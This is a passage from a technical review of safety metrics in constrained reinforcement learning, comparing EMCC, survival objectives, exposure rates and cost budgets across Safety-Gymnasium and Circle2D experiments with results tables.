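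Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, so that safe behavior late in training cannot hide dangerous behavior early on. In their experiments, they average only the highest tenth of the batch scores, so the figures describe only the worst batches.

They built a small task, Circle2D, to test the measure. The agent starts to the right of a circular forbidden region and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre. The best permitted position is inside a corridor that cuts into the circle from the far left, so the agent has to go around the circle to reach it. Levels 2 and 3 add shallower cutouts that can trap an agent before it finds the corridor. Episodes last at most 50 steps, each step in the region costs 1, and the cost limit is 5.

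They also used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. In all of them, they trained TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO, SAC-Lagrangian, WCSAC with a limit on the worst half of outcomes, and SAC-LB, which replaces the multiplier with a smooth barrier function. Each result averages three seeds. These are the cases where EMCC and the training cost rate differ most clearly:

| Task and algorithm | Training cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final return | Final mean cost |
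|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D level 3, CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.20 | −19.2 | 8.3 |
| Circle2D level 3, WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 | −15.4 | 0.01 |
| Circle2D level 3, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | −4.4 | 9.0 |
| Point Circle 1, CPO | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 35.5 | 13.2 |
| Point Circle 1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 19.8 | 74.7 |
| Point Circle 1, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 57.5 | 182.4 |
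| Point Goal 1, CPO | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.4 | 42.6 |
| Point Goal 1, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 25.7 | 57.1 |

### Where EMCC and the cost rate disagree

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate on Circle2D's third level, but in their worst batches from the last third of training, CPO's longest stays in unsafe states took up about 10 of 50 steps and WCSAC's about 25. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. This comparison is their best evidence that equal cost rates can hide differences in safety. However, CPO's final policy exceeded the cost limit, while WCSAC's incurred almost no cost.

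TRPO-Lagrangian shows how EMCC can mislead. On levels 1 to 3, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, yet its agent drove through the forbidden region towards the centre. On level 3 the agent incurred cost on 9 steps per episode, and nine steps in a row out of 50 give a share of 0.18, close to the measured 0.19. The cost rate correctly ranked TRPO-Lagrangian as the worst of the five algorithms on that level. Eckel and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. If EMCC is low and steady while the cost stays above the limit, the algorithm has probably settled on an unsafe policy.

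In Point Circle, SAC-Lagrangian had about twice TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate, but by the end of training its stays in the unsafe region were much shorter. It also scored slightly better than CPO on expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) in the last third of training, although its final policy averaged 182 unsafe steps per episode and CPO's averaged 13. Ranking SAC-Lagrangian as safer than CPO would be right only if many short violations did very little harm.

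The Goal result comes closest to the original Safety Gym tasks. CPO was in hazards for 1% of its training steps and SAC-Lagrangian for 6%, but CPO's longest stays were about twice as long. In 1,000-step episodes, their EMCC scores in the last third of training correspond to stays of about 190 steps for CPO and 100 for SAC-Lagrangian. CPO's return was close to zero, so its robot may have stopped inside hazards, while SAC-Lagrangian's robot crossed them on the way to its goals.

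Some of these differences may come from how EMCC handles batches. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10 episodes per batch, or 20 in Point Circle, and the other three algorithms collected one. Suppose one episode in 100 contains a continuous violation lasting half the episode, and the others contain no violations. With one episode per batch, the worst tenth of batches average 0.05. With ten episodes per batch, nearly a tenth of the batches contain such an episode, so the worst tenth average 0.48 even though the robot behaves the same way.

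This bias works against CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. It makes CPO's advantage over WCSAC on Circle2D more convincing, but it weakens the comparisons with SAC-Lagrangian on the Point tasks.

Dividing by episode length raises a different problem. In a speed-limit task with the Hopper robot, where episodes can end early, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episode costs than SAC-LB in the first third of training but a higher EMCC, 0.85 against 0.76. TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were much shorter, and Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely. But a robot that speeds for 17 consecutive steps of a 20-step episode scores 0.85, while one that speeds for 760 consecutive steps of a 1,000-step episode scores 0.76. The first is more dangerous only if harm depends on the share of the episode spent speeding rather than the total time.

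### Do brief contacts teach more?

Eckel and colleagues also prefer brief contacts because, they argue, experience near the boundary of a forbidden region helps the neural networks locate it, while a long stay inside adds less. This is plausible with an indicator cost, which changes only at the boundary. Steps just inside and just outside help locate that change, and further steps in the middle of the region add little because the cost there is always 1.

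This is a weak argument about safety because it concerns the value of the data, not the harm done in collecting it. A robot that brushes against a person 25 times may learn exactly where the person is and still hurt them each time. Eckel and colleagues add that long violations are more harmful than a few occasional ones, but they assume this without testing it.

Their results also do not show that a low EMCC is associated with better learning. On Circle2D's first level, only SAC-LB reached the corridor within the cost limit, by exploring along the boundary. TRPO-Lagrangian ignored the forbidden region, yet had a lower EMCC than SAC-LB in each third of training. CPO also explored the boundary but never settled in the corridor.

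### Early and late violations

The total also doesn't depend on whether violations come early or late in an episode. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train policies with an objective in which timing matters. Each violation reduces the weight of the reward on that step and all later steps, as though the episode might have ended there. A cost of c multiplies the weight by e^(−λc), where λ sets the strength of the effect and is not the Lagrange multiplier. They argue that a budget suits quantities such as fuel or total exposure, but not limits that apply at each moment, such as the torque on a joint.

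To compare their objective with a cost budget, they define a violation-depth profile. "Depth" here means the cost accumulated so far, not the distance into a hazard. For each level b, the profile gives the expected number of steps on which the accumulated cost is at least b, with later steps discounted. Without discounting, three 1,000-step episodes with a total cost of 25 would have these profiles:

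| Accumulated cost of at least | Stay at steps 1–25 | One graze every 40 steps | Stay at steps 976–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 steps | 961 steps | 25 steps |
| 13 | 988 steps | 481 steps | 13 steps |
| 25 | 976 steps | 1 step | 1 step |

The profile separates the three episodes, but mainly by when their costs occurred. A collision on the last step can injure someone as badly as one on the first. The profile also uses the same cost signal as the total, so it cannot separate the rim of a hazard from its centre, or a slow touch from a fast one, unless the signal already differs between them.

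The survival objective gives most weight to the first violations. With λ = 0.2, 25 unsafe steps reduce the weight of later rewards to less than 1%, so further violations have little effect on the objective. Milosevic and colleagues prove that their survival measure can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without bound. The two measures agree only if the profile falls exponentially from a particular starting value, in which case a limit on survival has the same effect as a budget on discounted cost.

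They used this condition to predict where their method would work in place of a budget in Safety-Gymnasium. The profile of an unconstrained HalfCheetah policy came close to the required form. In the Button task with Car, the profile had nearly the right shape but the wrong height, and fixed-λ versions of their method either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of their reward. In the Goal task with Point, the profile was inconclusive, but one of their two algorithms met the limit after 3 million steps, with a return of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3. The profile seems useful for deciding when survival can replace a count, but these experiments do not test whether survival or the count measures harm.

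### Counting exposures instead of steps

In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a language model to write cost functions, and judge the trained policies partly by two rates. The hazardous area exposure rate is the number of exposures divided by the number of episodes, and the task completion rate is the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal.

They do not specify whether two entries in one episode count as one exposure or two. If each entry counts, a single stay of 25 steps scores 1 and 25 grazes score 25, which reverses EMCC's ranking. If the measure counts episodes with any exposure, both score 1.

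On a goal task with the Point robot, unconstrained PPO finished every episode, with an exposure rate of 0.220. The best version of E2CFD also finished every episode and had no exposures. Another version had an exposure rate of 0.013 but finished 86.7% of its episodes, so part of its safety may have come from not reaching the goal. The hazards were in the same places in every episode, which makes them easier to avoid than in Safety Gym's random layouts.

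### Who decides how bad a contact is

Every alternative to the plain count needs a judgement of harm that the simulator does not supply. In the simulation, being at the centre of a hazard affects the robot no differently from being at the rim. A designer who assigns a higher cost to the centre assumes that the circle represents something like a fire rather than a no-entry zone. EMCC likewise assumes that long stays are worse than repeated entries. A fair defence of the indicator is that it avoids these guesses and has a meaning anyone can check.

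Giving every unsafe step the same weight is a judgement. For solid objects, the simulator also calculates quantities relevant to harm, such as the speed of a vase, but converting them into a cost still requires someone to choose how much each unit counts. The settings in zifanwu's copy give one metre per second of vase speed the same cost as one step of contact, and nothing in the physics supports that choice.

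Researchers can avoid choosing weights themselves by publishing the length of each stay, the kind of object and the speed of contact alongside the total. Readers who know what the circles and blocks represent can then apply suitable weights, which they couldn't do from a total of 25 alone.

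## How the budget and the test procedure change the reported result

A published cost total also depends on choices unrelated to harm, such as the cost budget, the length of training and how researchers test the finished policy. So two groups running the same algorithm on the same task can report average costs that differ by a factor of two.

### The return–cost frontier

Every possible policy for a task can be plotted as a point, with average episode cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. The return–cost frontier is the upper edge of these points. No policy has both a higher return and a lower cost than one on the frontier. Choosing a budget amounts to choosing a place along it.

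The slope of the frontier is the extra return gained by permitting one more unsafe step. This is the shadow price from the shortcut example, which fell from 0.4 at a budget of 10 to 0.1 at a budget of 50. Tightening the budget slightly reduces return a lot where the frontier is steep, but very little where it is flat.

Nobody knows the true frontier of a robot task, but researchers can estimate it by training many policies. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues did this for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). Four were level 1 navigation tasks with the Point robot, and four were speed-limit tasks with walking or running robots. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per multiplier and 35 million steps per run. They then averaged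 return and cost over the last 5% of training.

The estimated frontiers have very different shapes. In Circle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. In Button, the slope is roughly constant. With the Hopper robot, the frontier is steep below 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300.

Hopper's second steep stretch can't belong to the true frontier. Before each episode, a robot could choose at random between a policy with a cost of 25 and one from the top of that stretch. Its average results would lie on a straight line between the two, which passes above the flatter stretch, so better policies than the ones PPO found must exist there. Spoor and colleagues also tried SAC on Circle, with fewer multipliers and five seeds, and it gave a worse trade-off than PPO, so an estimated frontier depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

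The multipliers in this study are not slopes, because Spoor and colleagues used the same gradient rescaling as Stooke and colleagues, which gives reward and cost equal weight when the multiplier is 1.

### Eight tasks at two budgets

Spoor and colleagues next compared three ways of setting the multiplier. One used a fixed value, chosen from the earlier sweep to suit the budget. The others adjusted the multiplier during training, either with the ordinary update, a gradient rule, or with PID control. Each cell below gives the average return over ten seeds, with the average cost in brackets:

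| Task | Budget | Fixed | Gradient rule | PID | Highest return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) | Fixed |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) | PID |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) | Gradient |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) | None |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) | Gradient |
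| Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) | PID |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) | Gradient |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) | Gradient |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) | Gradient |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418) | Gradient |
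| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) | Gradient |

On the Goal task, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 under the gradient rule cut the return from 22.8 to 6.6, or about one unit of return for each unsafe step removed from the budget. PID control kept the return at 22.3 with a budget of 10, but its cost was 27.5, nearly three times the budget.

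Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best. In the navigation tasks, the gradient rule won three of four comparisons at a budget of 10 and none at 25, where PID control won three. Researchers who tested only one of these budgets could have recommended whichever rule won more comparisons there, with apparently good evidence.

Some of the wins depend on how strictly the budget is applied. At a budget of 25, two of the methods exceeded the limit in Goal by about half a step. If a cost up to 5% over budget counted as a pass, the fixed multiplier would win that comparison and the one for Walker2d at 400. Ant's results also show that training was unreliable. Under the gradient rule, its return was lower at a budget of 400 than at 25. Any policy that meets the tighter budget also meets the looser one, so training at 400 must have missed better policies.

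The comparison is also a weak test of PID control. Spoor and colleagues used a single configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term, and they acknowledge this limit. At an excess of 17.5 unsafe steps, the proportional term adds less than 0.002 to the multiplier, far too little to damp any swings. The integral term adds the same amount at each update, so a constant excess of 17.5 would raise the multiplier from its starting value of 1 to about 4 over the 1,750 updates in a run. The fixed multiplier that met the budget of 10 in Goal was 4.67, so the PID version may not have had enough updates to reach the budget there. The gradient rule had a step size of 0.035, which is 350 times the integral gain. The results may therefore reflect the difference between slow and fast updates more than the effect of PID control.

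The table also gives a rough slope for each task, the return gained per extra unsafe step in an episode. Under the gradient rule, the slope was about 0.98 in Goal, 0.27 in Button, 0.23 in Push and zero in Circle. Spoor and colleagues call the speed-limit tasks more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their frontiers are generally steeper, although they attribute the steepness to the larger scale of the numbers. That comparison depends on the units of reward. Between the two budgets for Walker2d, a speed-limit task, each extra unsafe step added about 0.76 of return, or 0.02% of the robot's total. In Goal, each extra step added about 4% of the total, so the constraint in Goal was far more restrictive over these ranges.

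Because a single budget can favour one method by accident, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three budgets, with at least one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part. Their suggested budgets, none of which is the customary 25, are 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, 10 and 50 for Push, and 20 and 150 for Circle.

### One budget for every task, or one for each

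Other researchers already set budgets by task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) proposed PbCRL, which learns a cost function from judgements about which of two episodes is safer and whether each is safe at all. In the robot experiments, a program with access to the true costs made these judgements in place of humans. Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with two other methods that learn costs from feedback, PPO-BT and RLSF, and with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs.

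They used budgets of 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button in their main experiments, and then repeated them with a budget of 20 for every task. The table gives returns, again with costs in brackets:

| Method | Push, budget 35 | Push, budget 20 | Button, budget 40 | Button, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 (36.2) | 1.81 (19.8) | 8.96 (38.3) | 2.62 (18.5) |
| PbCRL | 3.20 (34.9) | 1.77 (20.7) | 8.73 (37.5) | 1.78 (19.1) |
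| PPO-BT | 4.09 (41.9) | 1.90 (28.2) | 9.01 (50.8) | 1.97 (25.7) |
| RLSF | 1.07 (20.1) | 0.73 (14.4) | −2.01 (4.3) | −2.73 (3.4) |

With the uniform budget, returns fell to near zero for every method in Push and Button, except for RLSF's negative return in Button. Li and colleagues report that this made the methods indistinguishable, but the methods' costs still differed. PPO-BT exceeded the budget of 20 by 41% in Push and 29% in Button, while PbCRL was within one step of it in both. PPO-BT's learned cost function was therefore still identifiable as too lenient.

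The low returns are roughly as expected from the frontier. PPO-Lagrangian lost about 0.18 of return in Push and 0.32 in Button for each unsafe step it avoided. These figures are close to the 0.23 and 0.27 from Spoor and colleagues' results, even though the two groups used different budgets and software.

Li and colleagues argue that using the same budget for every task is uninformative, because a loose budget does not constrain the agent on easy tasks and a tight one makes hard tasks infeasible. Their speed-limit results only partly support the claim about loose budgets. Raising the budget from 5 to 20 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return by 7% or less, so the choice between these budgets had little effect on return. But a budget of 20 was still strict, since unconstrained PPO averaged about 900 or more unsafe steps on the same three robots in Ji and colleagues' results.

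"Infeasible" is also too strong for Push and Button, because PPO-Lagrangian met the budget of 20 in both tasks, though it lost most of its return. If a user really could accept no more than 20 unsafe steps, that low return would be an important finding about the method, and raising the budget until the return recovered would hide it.

A budget that rises with task difficulty permits more unsafe contact in the tasks where contact is hardest to avoid. Li and colleagues allow twice as many unsafe steps in Button as in Goal, although Button, unlike Goal, has moving gremlins, which a designer might use to represent people. Setting a separate budget for each task also lets researchers pick, even unintentionally, the value that makes their own method look best.

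The case for separate budgets for each task is strongest when comparing learning algorithms, because a test in which every method barely improves gives little information about how well they learn. Researchers can limit their freedom to pick a favorable budget by fixing two or more budgets per task before training and reporting results for all of them. This takes a lot of compute, since each budget needs its own training runs. At the 23 processor core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues report, ten seeds at one more budget take about 230 core-hours for each task and method. When deciding whether a policy is acceptable, however, researchers should base the budget on the harm that an unsafe step represents and should not raise it because the task is difficult.

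### Dividing the cost by the budget

When experiments use several budgets, readers have to check each raw cost against its budget to see which policies passed. For Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues divide each cost by its budget, so any score up to 1 is a pass. Readers can also use these scores to compare violations relative to their budgets.

Dividing the cost by the budget removes the number of unsafe steps from the reported result. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 38.25 in Button with a budget of 40, and 4.82 on HalfCheetah with a budget of 5. Both come to 0.96, although the Button robot was unsafe for almost eight times as many steps. Changing the budget can also turn a fail into a pass when the policy behaves exactly the same. A policy with a cost of 37.6 scores 1.50 against a budget of 25, which is a fail, and 0.94 against a budget of 40, which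 is a pass.

Ji and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by using a budget of 25 throughout and publishing the undivided costs in an appendix. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's score of 1.50 on the level 1 Goal task with Point corresponds to a cost of 37.62. A reader can recover the number of steps that incurred a cost from a ratio only when the budget is reported with it, and cannot recover it from an average of ratios over tasks with different budgets.

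### Two costs for the same algorithm

Ji and colleagues' 37.62 is one of several published results for PPO-Lagrangian on this task. Spoor and colleagues report an average cost of 25.5, and Tetteh and Fleming, in the October 2026 study of worst episodes, report 55. Both groups set the budget at 25, so one result looks like near-perfect control and the other like a clear failure. Their procedures differ in several ways:

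| | Spoor and colleagues | Tetteh and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25.5 | 55 |
| Return | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Training steps | 35 million | 1 million |
| When they measured cost | Last 5% of training | After training, over 100 episodes per run |
| How the robot chose actions | At random from the policy's distribution | The mean of that distribution |
| Training runs | 10 | 4 |

Tetteh and Fleming's policies have a higher cost and less than half the return of the other group's. Different positions on the frontier can't alone explain this difference, because return rises with cost along the frontier.

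Tetteh and Fleming add the binary costs of different kinds of contact, but in the level 1 Goal task this gives the same total as the single indicator, so the rule for adding up costs is not the cause either.

The number of test episodes is unlikely to have caused the gap of nearly 30. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 80, the average over 100 episodes would have a standard error of only 8.

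Training length is the most plausible explanation. Spoor and colleagues collected 20,000 steps between updates of the multiplier, which gave them 1,750 updates. With the same batch size, a million steps would allow only 50 updates, and the policy would also have far less time to learn the task. The other algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps fit this explanation. TRPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and FOCOPS all reached returns above 25 on the task, but at average costs of 47 to 52, as if they had learned to reach goals before learning to avoid hazards. However, neither group varied only the length of training, so its effect is unproven.

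How each group measured cost could also affect the reported result. Spoor and colleagues averaged cost over about 1,750 episodes and some 88 successive policies per run, so swings above and below the budget largely cancel out. The gradient rule steers almost the same quantity towards 25 during training. Their result of 25.5 is therefore good evidence that the rule was working, but it doesn't show that the last policy in each run would average 25 in a separate test. Tetteh and Fleming tested the last policy, whose cost depends on where in a swing training stopped.

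Their test also removed the randomness in the robot's actions. During training, PPO draws each action from a distribution around a mean, and the multiplier is adjusted according to the costs those random actions produce. Using only the mean could raise or lower the cost. A robot that steers close to a hazard might stop straying into it. But a robot whose mean action leaves it almost motionless inside a hazard could stay there for hundreds of steps, when random variation might have moved it out after 50. Rare episodes of this kind can't explain the whole excess, because the average cost is still about 36 without the worst tenth of episodes.

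Ji and colleagues compared their own version of PPO-Lagrangian with OpenAI's original code on this task, at the same budget. Their version scored 1.50 (about 38 unsafe steps), while OpenAI's scored 0.77 (about 19) and also had the higher return. Part of the difference may be chance, because the comparison used only ten evaluation rounds, and the comparison does not identify which setting was responsible. Still, it suggests that two implementations of the same algorithm can differ enough for one to pass and the other to fail.

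A small experiment would separate the main likely causes of the gap, training length and the choice of actions. Researchers could save the policy from a single run after 1 million and after 35 million steps, and test both copies on the same 100 layouts, once with actions sampled from the policy and once with its mean actions. Comparing the four average costs would show how much each cause contributes. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and both groups' settings would test most of the other possible causes.

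### Reading one row of a results table

In Tetteh and Fleming's main results table, the row for PPO-Lagrangian on this task gives four runs, a return of 10.2, a mean cost of 55, and the cost of the worst tenth of episodes. The number 55 means little until the reader adds details from elsewhere in the paper:

| Detail | For this row | What it means for the cost of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 25 | The policies exceeded it by 30, or 120% |
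| Aggregation rule | Sum of binary costs | Only hazards count here, so 55 is a number of unsafe steps |
| Training length | 1 million steps | The result describes a short training run |
| Action sampling | Mean action | The robot acted without the randomness it had in training |
| Test episodes | 100 per run, 1,000 steps each | Robots were in hazards for 5.5% of the time |
| Seeds | 4 training runs | A single unlucky run could move the average noticeably |
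| Return | 10.2 | Other algorithms earned about 25 at slightly lower cost |

For the test episodes, Tetteh and Fleming reset the simulator with the same 100 random seeds for every policy, so all the algorithms should face the same layouts. This makes comparisons within the table fairer, because no algorithm gets an easier set. However, the four runs also share these 100 layouts instead of covering 400, so averaging over runs does not cancel out the effect of an unusually crowded set.

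The row supports only the claim that, after a million training steps, this version of PPO-Lagrangian produced policies that spent more than twice the permitted time in hazards and reached few goals. In Spoor and colleagues' training runs, PPO-Lagrangian came close to a budget of 25 on this task with more than twice this version's return. Li and colleagues' version averaged a cost of 20.7 against a budget of 20 in their Goal task, with a return of 23.5.
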